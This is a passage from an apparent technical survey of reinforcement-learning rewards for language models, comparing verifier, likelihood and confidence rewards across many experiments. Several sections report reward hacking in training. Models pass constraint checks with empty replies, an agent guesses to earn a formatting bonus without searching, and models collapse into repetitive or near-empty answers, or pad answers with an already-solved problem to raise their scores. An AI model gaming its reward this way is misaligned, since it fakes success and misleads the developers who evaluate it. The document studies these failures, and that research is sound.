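| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, very short responses also earned the bonus, and the result was no better than with the verifier alone. Responses grew longer and worse without the upper bound.

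Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. If all eight responses pass and half earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, just as if the others had failed. This may explain why CALIF preserved quality at every value of α tested, from 0.001 to 1.0. But when some responses fail, an empty response that passes still scores far above a good one that doesn't. CALIF therefore protects quality mainly on prompts where the model already writes some responses that both pass and answer the request.

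Across the five configurations, CALIF improved constraint satisfaction less than half as much as the verifier did. One reason may be the lower bound, which comes from the original model's attempt at the full prompt. That attempt often ignored the constraint and so reads like an ordinary answer. A response that meets an unusual constraint may be too improbable to earn the bonus. The upper bound can also deny any reward to a good but very predictable response.

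### Whether the quality scores can be trusted

Response quality is also scored automatically. In the training experiments, a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each response as an answer to the request alone, without the constraint. Obeying the constraint therefore causes some loss of quality under this measure. If every few words must be in French, even the best possible reply will look odd to the judge. The judge's instructions also mention depth and creativity, which short replies usually lack. Annotators had removed IFBench prompts whose constraints were incompatible with the request, but a compatible constraint can still make a good answer harder to write.

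This doesn't justify a reply like "config", but it complicates the comparison with CALIF. CALIF's responses met fewer constraints, so fewer of them lost quality by meeting one. It is fairer to compare only the prompts that changed from failing to passing. On those, CALIF lowered quality by 0.28 points and the verifier by 2.05, although the prompts CALIF learned to pass may have been easier.

In a second test, GPT-5.6 Sol compared responses from the two methods directly. It judged each pair in both orders, which guards against a preference for whichever response comes first, but not against the judge's other biases, including any preference for longer text. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied the rest.

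Three benchmarks with written criteria for each prompt provide a more independent check. Their nine measures give 45 comparisons across the five configurations. CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of these, while training with the verifier alone did so in 14. Verifier-only training beat CALIF in four, all concerning format, which is closest to what the verifier rewarded. Language models also grade these criteria, but a question about one requirement leaves less room for a model's general preferences than a rating from 1 to 10.

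Qwen3-4B in thinking mode accounted for six of the verifier's 14 improvements. On AdvancedIF, which uses expert-written criteria, the share of this model's responses that met every criterion rose from 41.1% to 44.6%, slightly below the 46.2% reached with CALIF. Training on constraints can therefore improve instruction following more broadly, at least in a model that can reason about how to combine the constraint with the request.

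*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports much larger gains from a mixed reward. Its developers started with a model that had already learned to reason, then trained it on 14,000 prompts with program-checked constraints and 13,000 conversations with criteria marked by a program or an LLM judge. IFBench rose from 63.8% to 77.8% and AdvancedIF from 45.5% to 62.9%, while science and mathematics scores stayed about the same. The AdvancedIF gain is good evidence of better instruction following. The IFBench gain is harder to interpret, because half of the prompts had no check on whether the response answered the request, and the team did not rate the quality of the IFBench responses. Final responses also became shorter. The developers attribute this to greater precision, but Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that the responses may instead have left out content.

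Reflection AI used a stricter reward for its open model Beam. For prompts with program-checked constraints, a response earned a reward only if it passed the check and a judge found that it genuinely addressed the request. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training on the check alone had led the model to circumvent the task.

### What this implies for mathematics and code

A rule-based reward is more dangerous when a response can easily pass without doing the task. If the rule only checks that a response contains five numbers, a model can pass without using the question at all. Guesses at a competition problem with an integer answer are rarely right, so most responses that pass must contain a solution or something close to one. Multiple-choice questions offer less protection, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Unit tests require a program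 to produce correct outputs, but only for the inputs they cover.

Verifiers accordingly produce better results in these areas. In the *Rufus-Air* project, a reward for passing every one of up to 50 selected tests raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, from 68.6% to 75.9%. None of these problems closely matched the text of a training problem. An earlier training stage that used answer checks raised the GPQA score from 68.2% to 73.5%. AIME scores fell by almost three points in that stage, but this is within the variation between repeated runs.

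Shortcuts reappear whenever a model can earn part of the reward without doing the task. *Rufus-Air* originally gave its web-searching agent a small bonus for putting its final answer in a box, but removed the bonus after the agent learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

Even accurate checks do not reward clear explanations or readable, secure code. *Rufus-Air* reports that final responses, excluding the reasoning before them, grew longer during supervised training and outcome-based reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful. It therefore adds a final training stage with a reward model.

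## Whether the likelihood of a reference answer can replace a verifier

A rule-based verifier can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", an exact-match check rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Several research teams therefore replaced the check with a reward based on the likelihood of the reference answer, but they disagree about how to turn that likelihood into a score.

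### From reasoning to a score

The training program appends the reference answer to the model's reasoning and computes the probability of each reference token. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, found that training was unstable when they split the text after the complete answer tag. The tag's final bracket can merge with the text after it into a single token, so they cut the reasoning just before the bracket instead.

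For a reference answer of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, let P be their product. The table shows four rewards and their values when every token has a probability of 0.8.

| Reward | Formula | 2-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | P | 0.64 | 0.0000000002 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + pₘ) / m | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₘ | −0.45 | −22.3 |
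| Multi-sample log-probability (JEPO) | log[(P₁ + … + P_G) / G] | −0.45 | −22.3 |

Suppose better reasoning raises every token's probability from 0.80 to 0.85. The VeriFree reward rises by 0.08 for the two-token answer but barely changes for the 100-token answer, whose probability grows more than 400-fold but only from about 2 in 10 billion to 9 in 100 million. The 100-token answer's log-probability rises by 6.1, and the mean token probability rises by 0.05 at either length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could rescale VeriFree's tiny differences to a normal size, but a single sample with a probability hundreds of times higher than the others would then receive nearly all the credit.

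*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO, which scores G samples of reasoning together. A model's overall probability of giving the reference answer is its probability of giving that answer after a particular piece of reasoning, averaged over all the reasoning it might write. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms of these probabilities is never higher than the logarithm of their average, and is usually lower. JEPO narrows this gap by averaging the G samples' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Each sample's credit is the group's score minus the score the group would have without it.

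As a result, JEPO penalizes failed attempts less. If the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one sample of reasoning and 0.001 after another, comparing the log-probabilities gives the samples credits of +6.8 and −6.8. JEPO gives them +6.1 and −0.7.

### The supervised half of the update

A verifier's score does not depend on the model's parameters, but these rewards do. Training can therefore raise them in two ways, by making helpful reasoning more common or by making the reference answer more probable after whatever reasoning the model wrote. With R(z) for the reward of reasoning z, the gradient has a term for each:

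∇J = average over z of [ R(z) · ∇log π(z | x) + ∇R(z) ]

With the log-probability reward, ∇R(z) is ∇log π(a* | x, z), where a* is the reference answer. This is the gradient used in ordinary supervised learning on a*, except that the model's own reasoning comes before the answer. The VeriFree reward multiplies this term by π(a* | x, z), so the term has little effect unless the reasoning already supports the answer.

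Zhou and colleagues consider this weighting an advantage. In their example, the model concludes that 7 apples remain, but the correct answer is 6. The log-probability version still trains the model to write "6" after that reasoning, which may teach it to ignore its own reasoning. Tang and colleagues varied the weight of the supervised term in JEPO and found that it should be between 0 and 0.01 for short mathematical answers, but around 1 for long ones.

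Yu and colleagues leave the supervised term out of RLPR. They apply the reward to everything the model wrote, including its final answer, even though that answer doesn't affect the score. If sound reasoning ends in a wrong answer, RLPR reinforces the wrong answer too.

VeriFree is closer to a verifier than the other rewards are. If only one wording of the answer is correct, its average gradient is the same as that of an exact-match check. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance is never higher, because VeriFree uses the model's exact probability of giving the correct answer instead of the result of one sampled answer. This equivalence no longer holds when several wordings are correct, so reasoning that leads to "1.6" may receive little reward if the reference answer is "8/5". When the researchers added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, results improved slightly.

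### Short answers in many subjects

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with the small trained verifier that Yin and colleagues also used. The table shows accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

| Base model | MMLU-Pro: before | Verifier | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: before | Verifier | VeriFree |
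|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matched or slightly exceeded the verifier at every model size. A model trained with VeriFree on data without math also improved on math tests, so it learned more than facts about the training subjects. But this verifier is a modest standard for comparison, because Aggarwal and colleagues found that it worked poorly as a reward when answers were complex expressions.

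Other teams have had less success with VeriFree. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and averaged its accuracy over six tests. VeriFree reached 44.9%, compared with 46.5% for exact matching, 47.6% for a more flexible rule and 47.7% for the trained verifier. After training on mathematics problems, VeriFree scored 45.5%, above exact matching at 40.5% but below the flexible rule at 47.7%. The methods ranked the same way on both datasets when the 8B model was used. Xiao and colleagues mention no limit on the length of reference answers like the seven-token one, so longer answers may have contributed to VeriFree's weak result outside mathematics.

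In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), a version of VeriFree performed as well as a reward for correctness only when every answer in the training set was an integer. With other kinds of answers, differences in formatting added noise to the reward.

Xiao and colleagues propose a softer reward that scores the answer the model actually wrote. For a written answer a and sampled reasoning z₁ to z_M, it is

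Σ π(a | zⱼ) · π(a* | zⱼ) / Σ π(a | zⱼ)

An answer's reward is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on the reasoning most likely to produce the answer being scored. Two wordings of the same answer tend to follow from the same reasoning, so a correct answer earns a high score even if its wording differs from the reference. On a counting problem with the answer 14, the reward was 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and 0.00004 for 94. Partial credit for 13 is questionable, since a near miss can come from sound reasoning or from a lucky guess.

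After training on data outside mathematics, the 4B model averaged 48.7% with this reward, higher than with any of the other four. After training on mathematics, it scored about the same as with the flexible rule. Training took 67 hours, compared with 55 for the rule and 59 for VeriFree, so dropping the verifier did not save time here.

### Results from RLPR outside mathematics

Yu and colleagues trained three models on 77,000 questions from which they had removed the mathematics category. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of general and scientific reasoning.

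| Starting model | Before | Rule | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 24.3 | 32.4 | 33.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Inst | 40.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9 | 54.7 | 56.1 |

The rule's weakness outside mathematics probably explains part of RLPR's lead. Annotators labeled eight answers to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general questions, and the researchers scored each reward on how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rule scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, where it missed many correct answers. The trained verifier scored 0.92 and 0.69. Mean token probability beat the verifier on both sets, even when computed by a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

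Using the mean was essential. When Yu and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole answer instead, accuracy on TheoremQA, which tests the use of scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% scored by the untrained Qwen model. In their own run of VeriFree, which uses a similar reward but was limited to short answers, accuracy reached 47.6%.

RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction alone cannot change group-relative advantages, so any benefit must come from the floor at zero or from its effect on which prompts RLPR discards. The floor gives the same score to all samples of reasoning that do worse than no reasoning. Without the subtraction and floor, TheoremQA accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

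### A matched comparison with a binary reward

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) isolated the effect of the reward more cleanly by changing only the reward between runs. Each run trained the same Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on the same 21,204 general and mathematical questions. One run used a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and another used the log-probability of the reference answer.

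| Average accuracy | Before | Binary reward | Log-probability | GeneralThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 28.8 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 31.2 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

The two rewards worked equally well for mathematics and science, and the log-probability reward was better on all four general tests. Three of those tests are versions of MMLU, so their results are not independent. The models also always chose the most probable token when answering, which hides the main weakness of log-probability training.

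GeneralThinker also adjusts credit token by token. It compares each reasoning token's log-probability when the prompt includes the correct answer with its log-probability under the original model when the prompt does not. Tokens that the answer makes more probable receive up to 10% more credit than the sample's overall advantage would give them, and others receive up to 10% less. Without safeguards against extreme values and reversals of direction, this adjustment lowered the general average from 36.4% to 34.3%.

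The 2.5-point gain over log-probability alone in mathematics and science looks less reliable. More than half of it comes from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of only four of the test's 40 problems. Piao and Park also acknowledge that the signal may favor wording or formatting associated with the answer instead of the steps that produced it.

### Equal accuracy from different probabilities

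Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the likelihood rewards with each other, with a rule-based reward and with supervised training. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. For mathematics, they used MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The rule-based reward was 100 for an exact match, 10 for a wrong answer in the correct format and 0 for anything else.

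They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most probable token, and with sampling, where it draws tokens according to their probabilities. They also measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the reference answer's tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a geometric mean of one half. The table shows two of the four combinations.

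| Training | Llama, MATH: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity | Qwen, DeepScaleR: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 2.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
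| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

Greedy accuracy hardly depended on the reward. The largest difference was on Llama with DeepScaleR, where the likelihood rewards scored two to four points higher than exact matching. Each result averages only two runs. Supervised training on the answers alone did not improve accuracy, so the reasoning was necessary for these problems.

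The sampled scores differ because the log-probability reward favors probabilities that match how often each answer is correct. Suppose that after some line of reasoning, the correct answer is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. The probability reward is highest, on average, when the model always answers A. The log-probability reward is highest when the model gives A 60% and B 40%, because complete certainty in A would incur an unlimited penalty whenever B was correct. Greedy decoding picks A under either reward and is right 60% of the time. Sampling from the 60–40 split is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

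This also explains the perplexities. Lowering the probability of the correct answer from 1% to zero barely reduces the expected reward under exact matching, but the log-probability reward penalizes it heavily. A developer who wants only the single best answer can decode greedily and lose little by training on exact matching, but one who wants the model's probabilities to reflect its chance of being right has a reason to prefer the log-probability reward.

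JEPO did not consistently improve on the simpler log-probability reward under greedy decoding. Tang and colleagues had found the single-sample version weaker on MATH, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute that result to sampling the answers.

### Long answers and the disappearance of reasoning

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 training examples each from Alpaca, which contains general instructions with written replies, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs. No rule could check these answers, so they measured only how well the trained models predicted the reference text. The reasoning lengths below include a few formatting tokens, which is why the supervised model's length is five tokens.

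| Training | Llama, proofs: perplexity | Reasoning tokens | Qwen, Alpaca: perplexity | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.62 | 474 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 3.66 | 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.46 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.44 | 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.45 | 17 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |

The probability of the whole reference answer was useless as a reward for proofs, as expected, because the product of many token probabilities is close to zero. On Alpaca, it helped Qwen a little and made Llama worse. The paper's abstract attributes this failure to probability-based methods in general, but the mean token probability gave results very close to those of the log-probability in all four combinations of model and dataset.

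The successful rewards did no better than supervised training, and they reached that performance by nearly eliminating the reasoning. With only a few tokens left before the answer, the supervised half of the update accounts for almost all of the learning. A developer could get the same result from supervised training alone, without sampling any reasoning.

The researchers traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and found that longer reasoning on the same problem tended to lower the log-probability of the reference answer. The reference answer was most predictable when it directly followed the question, with no reasoning. Reinforcement learning compares samples for the same prompt, so it favored short reasoning from the beginning. The relationship disappeared when the researchers pooled the samples for all the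 proof problems, possibly because problems that prompt longer reasoning also have more predictable proofs.

Reasoning also shortened at first when they trained on mathematics with log-probability rewards, but it later recovered. A short numerical answer is hard to predict without working it out, so useful reasoning eventually earns a higher reward than no reasoning. In a long proof, each token follows many tokens of the correct proof, which may already contain most of what the reasoning could contribute. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model may also do some of the necessary computation internally while it processes a long answer. They also consider that long reasoning may take longer to improve, but note that this does not explain why the probability reward caused no initial shortening on mathematics problems.

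They tried three remedies:

- A stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning closer to its original length but made the reference answers less predictable.
- A penalty for each token below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same drawback.
- A "warm start" first trained the model to predict reference answers after its own unedited reasoning. Reasoning then settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched supervised training.

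The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another approach, Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probabilities vary most between samples of reasoning. This should reduce the influence of text that is predictable whatever the model wrote beforehand. The small decline in overall predictability would matter less if the few tokens that express the main idea of a proof became easier to predict.

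### Where JEPO beat supervised training

Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs from the same source. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 models trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than models given supervised training for the same number of passes through the data, and their performance levelled off at a better value. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that Tang's training ran about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang's models were also larger, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

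The gain depended on the supervised term. When Tang and colleagues reduced its weight to 0.01, the 70B model improved much more slowly, and when they removed it, the model stopped improving at a worse level. They suggest that reasoning about a proof is usually an outline, so the model still has to write much of the proof. Adding reasoning did help by this measure, but the researchers did not check whether the models' own proofs were correct, and a model can get better at predicting textbook proofs without getting better at proving theorems.

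In a further experiment that came closer to measuring correctness, Tang and colleagues trained the 70B model on about 22,000 mathematics problems. Their rule could not check the answers to at least 40% of these problems. They graded test answers with the rule and, where it found no match, by a majority of five votes from a 70B language model. JEPO reached slightly higher accuracy than training with the rule, especially on the uncheckable problems. When the rule alone graded the answers, the model trained with the rule improved faster. Training with the rule also raised accuracy on problems it could not check, so a reward that covers only part of the data can still improve accuracy on the rest.

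### When the reasoning itself grows long

Likelihood rewards may also become less informative as reasoning lengthens, even if the answer is short. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the reference answer's probability after reasoning that ended correctly and incorrectly. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, these probabilities became harder to tell apart as the reasoning lengthened, and the scores within each group of samples moved closer together. GRPO then magnifies these small differences, which may be mostly noise.

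The paper also gives a proof that such scores converge, but it assumes that the variation specific to each piece of reasoning fades with length. For two pieces of equal length, that variation is the entire difference between their scores, so the proof assumes most of its conclusion. The measurements are stronger evidence. They are consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that reasoning length and reward are almost uncorrelated, because the average reward can stay the same as reasoning gets longer even if the reward becomes worse at separating right from wrong.

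Kao and colleagues address this by choosing prompts less likely to produce nearly equal scores and penalizing unnecessary length when scores are close together. Their method outperformed RLPR on six of seven tests, by up to four points. That suggests the problem is manageable at the lengths they studied, but it would be much harder to manage in models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

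### Which skills improve

Like verifier rewards, likelihood rewards improve a model's ability to reason its way to a short, known answer. In mathematics, where rules already recognize most correct answers, the likelihood adds little accuracy, although using its logarithm as the reward gives much better calibrated probabilities. The RLPR and GeneralThinker results indicate that likelihood rewards help more in subjects where rules reject correct answers because of their wording. Xiao and colleagues' results show that this advantage depends on the exact reward and on the reference answers.

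For long answers, training with the log-probability reward has so far given the same results as supervised training, except in the longer JEPO runs. None of these experiments tested whether replies became more helpful, clearer or more faithful to a user's instructions. The reward directly encourages these qualities only if the reference answer has them.

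## Why rewarding a model's own probability leads to repetition or very short answers

Under a self-likelihood reward, a model can score higher simply by writing text that is easy to predict, whereas it cannot change a reference answer. Which text scores best depends on whether the reward sums or averages the tokens' log-probabilities.

### The arithmetic of stopping early and repeating

No token has a log-probability above 0, so adding tokens can never raise a reply's total log-probability. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of ending its reply before writing anything. The empty reply then has a log-probability of −13.8. A worked solution with a geometric mean probability of 0.8 per token loses an average of 0.22 per token and scores −44.6 after 200 tokens. The empty reply scores higher than any such solution longer than 61 tokens.

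The empty reply is far more likely than any particular solution, but there are so many possible solutions that in ordinary sampling the model nearly always writes one of them. A reward for high probability scores each answer separately, so the empty reply gets a higher reward than any solution, however many solutions there are.

Averaging over tokens removes the automatic penalty for length but rewards repetition, because a language model usually assigns a phrase a higher probability once it has appeared. If a ten-token phrase has a mean probability of 0.3 per token the first time and 0.95 in every later copy, each copy raises the average.

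| Copies of the phrase | Average log-probability per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −12.0 |
| 2 | −0.63 | −12.6 |
| 10 | −0.17 | −16.7 |

As tokens are added, the average log-probability keeps rising toward −0.05, while the sum keeps falling. Added text raises the average if it is more predictable than the text before it, even if it repeats nothing. Averaging can also reward very short answers, since a reply of three highly predictable tokens has a high average.

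Researchers knew about this problem before they used likelihood as a reward. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation made GPT-2 write bland text that often fell into loops, and that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated. Human writing was less predictable from word to word than this text. The paper proposed sampling from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. That changes only how words are picked from the model's probabilities, whereas a likelihood reward can train the model to repeat itself.

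### Maximizing the sum

Mittal and colleagues tested the effect of prolonged reinforcement learning on the summed reward, the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigned to the whole answer. They used no KL penalty. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same way with a reward for correct final answers. They trained the two 3-billion-parameter models for 500 steps and the stronger Qwen3-4B for 1,000. The table shows accuracy in percent.

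| Model and test | Before | Likelihood, stopped early | Likelihood, last step | Correct answers, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

The likelihood reward improved every model's performance at first, but performance collapsed as training continued. Qwen3-4B's reward kept rising throughout training while its answers grew shorter, so the algorithm was successfully maximizing the reward it was given. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but a developer needs problems with known answers to tell when to stop, and could use those problems to reward correctness instead.

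To test whether length was responsible, the researchers ignored the end-of-answer marker during training, so every answer ran to the length limit and the reward covered all of it. Qwen2.5-3B then finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%, and Llama at 44.5% instead of 1.9%. This is strong evidence that being able to stop early caused the collapse.

The test provides less evidence about repetition. When all answers have the same length, the sum and the average rank them identically, so this version of the reward should favor predictable filler. In testing, however, answers still ended at the first end marker, so any filler after it would not have affected accuracy. Some damage remained, with Qwen's chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts falling from 87.5% to 79.6%.

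A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. With the penalty, the training target becomes the model's original distribution raised to a power, and a weaker penalty means a higher power. Mittal and colleagues also trained models directly toward several of these targets. With a power of 2, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 61.3% on MATH-500, but Llama fell to 17.6%. With a power of 4, Qwen finished at 19.8% and Llama at 9.2%.

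Searching for probable answers without any training avoided the collapse. Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial answers as it writes, gave Qwen2.5-3B 69.2% on MATH-500, higher than training on correct answers did. The paper's claim that task rewards are consistently better than sharpening is therefore too strong. The advantage disappeared on the harder competitions, where beam search gave Qwen3-4B 30.0%, 26.7% and 6.7%, about the same as ordinary sampling or worse. Mittal and colleagues argue that search helps because limited computing power keeps it from reaching the most probable answer, which may be very short.

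### A small bonus for the average

Yoon and colleagues ran into the opposite failure when they added average likelihood to a verifier for instruction following. A response from Qwen3-1.7B that met at least one constraint earned its usual reward plus

0.1 · exp(average log-probability per token)

where a frozen copy of the model computed the average from the request alone. The exponential turns the average into a geometric mean probability, so the bonus could never exceed 0.1.

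Training raised this mean probability from 22% to 51%. The average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, while its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. The share of adjacent token pairs that were unique within a response fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Longer texts naturally repeat more pairs, but the extra 1,200 tokens apparently added almost nothing new, since these averages imply only about 300 different pairs in the long responses, compared with about 345 in the original short ones.

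The bonus grew by only about 0.03 points over the run, but it completely changed the model's behavior because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward.

Quality had also fallen with the verifier alone, so the bonus does not explain the whole decline. The bonus replaced replies that were too short to be useful with long, repetitive ones that were no better. CALIF's bounded bonus kept the share of unique pairs at 0.698.

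### Rewards for confidence

The log-probability of an answer depends only on the tokens the model chose. Other rewards measure how confident the model was at each step, using the probabilities of all the tokens it could have chosen. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced Intuitor, which trains a model with GRPO on a measure called self-certainty. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the self-certainty at one position is

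−(1/V) · Σ log(V · pⱼ)

and the reward is the average over the answer. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model rules more of them out. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.1. Lowering the three small probabilities to 0.0001 raises the score to 5.5, although the likely token has only gone from 97% to 99.97%. Self-certainty has no maximum, so training can keep increasing it long after the model's choice of words has stopped changing.

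The early results were good. Training with a confidence reward on mathematics problems without their answers raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached with a reward for correct answers. It had already scored 61.8% after ten updates, so further training didn't improve its score on this test. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training with the reward for correct mathematics answers. A smaller model that had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense learned to answer coherently, so a confidence reward can stop repetition at first.

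In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. Around the hundredth update, the trained model began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The added text was presumably easier to predict than the real solution, so it raised the average that served as the reward. The problem did not appear when the model being trained also computed the reward, and they concluded that updating the scorer along with the model prevents this exploitation.

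Later experiments contradict that conclusion. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared self-certainty with two other rewards, all computed by the model being trained. One was the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, and the other was low average entropy, meaning the model concentrates its probability on few tokens at each step. Both are adapted from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Each cell below shows MATH-500 accuracy after 20 and 80 updates.

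| Model | Before | Self-certainty | Average log-probability | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 → 45.4 | collapsed by 20 | 54.0 → collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 → 53.2 | 68.3 → 66.5 | 72.0 → 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 → 52.2 | 62.1 → 57.9 | 72.2 → 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 → 67.0 | 61.9 → 66.5 | 66.8 → 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 → 49.6 | 57.9 → collapsed | 61.9 → collapsed |

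Training with self-certainty as the reward made four of the five models worse. The paper describes early gains followed by decline as the general pattern, but both Qwen3 models trained with the low-entropy reward were still well above their starting points after 80 updates, and the mathematics model finished above its starting point with every reward.

In the runs that collapsed, answers suddenly became very short. All three rewards were averages, so this confirms that dividing by length does not prevent very short answers. The Qwen2.5-3B result also differs from Intuitor's, even though both teams used self-certainty with the same model, training problems and KL penalty. The length of training or the learning rate may explain the difference.

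### Why accuracy rises before it falls

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the early gain for Qwen2.5-3B came from better formatting. Before training, the model answered 291 MATH-500 problems correctly, but 31 of those answers were not in the required format. After 20 updates it answered 289 correctly, with only one in the wrong format. After 40 updates the number of correct answers had fallen to 261. (The paper prints this total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261.)

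Rewarding certainty also discourages words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often mark a point where a model reconsiders, because the model tends to be uncertain at these words. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates.

Less rechecking can help early in training. One problem asked for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 updates with the low-entropy reward, it solved the problem and stopped. After 80 updates, it added the x terms incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

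Models that already follow instructions have less to gain from these rewards. When Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the blends with higher initial entropy improved, while those with lower entropy barely did. They conclude that initial entropy determines whether the rewards work. However, the blends closer to the instruction-tuned model probably also made fewer formatting errors, so training would have less to fix regardless of their entropy.

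*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that training succeeds early and then collapses, and that different rewards fail in different ways. It also finds that the point at which a model collapses predicts how much the model gains from reinforcement learning. This fits the view that the base model largely determines what training can achieve.

### Attempts to prevent the decline

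One remedy is to train less. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, small datasets prevent collapse, and internal rewards are safe for brief training on the same questions the model has to answer.

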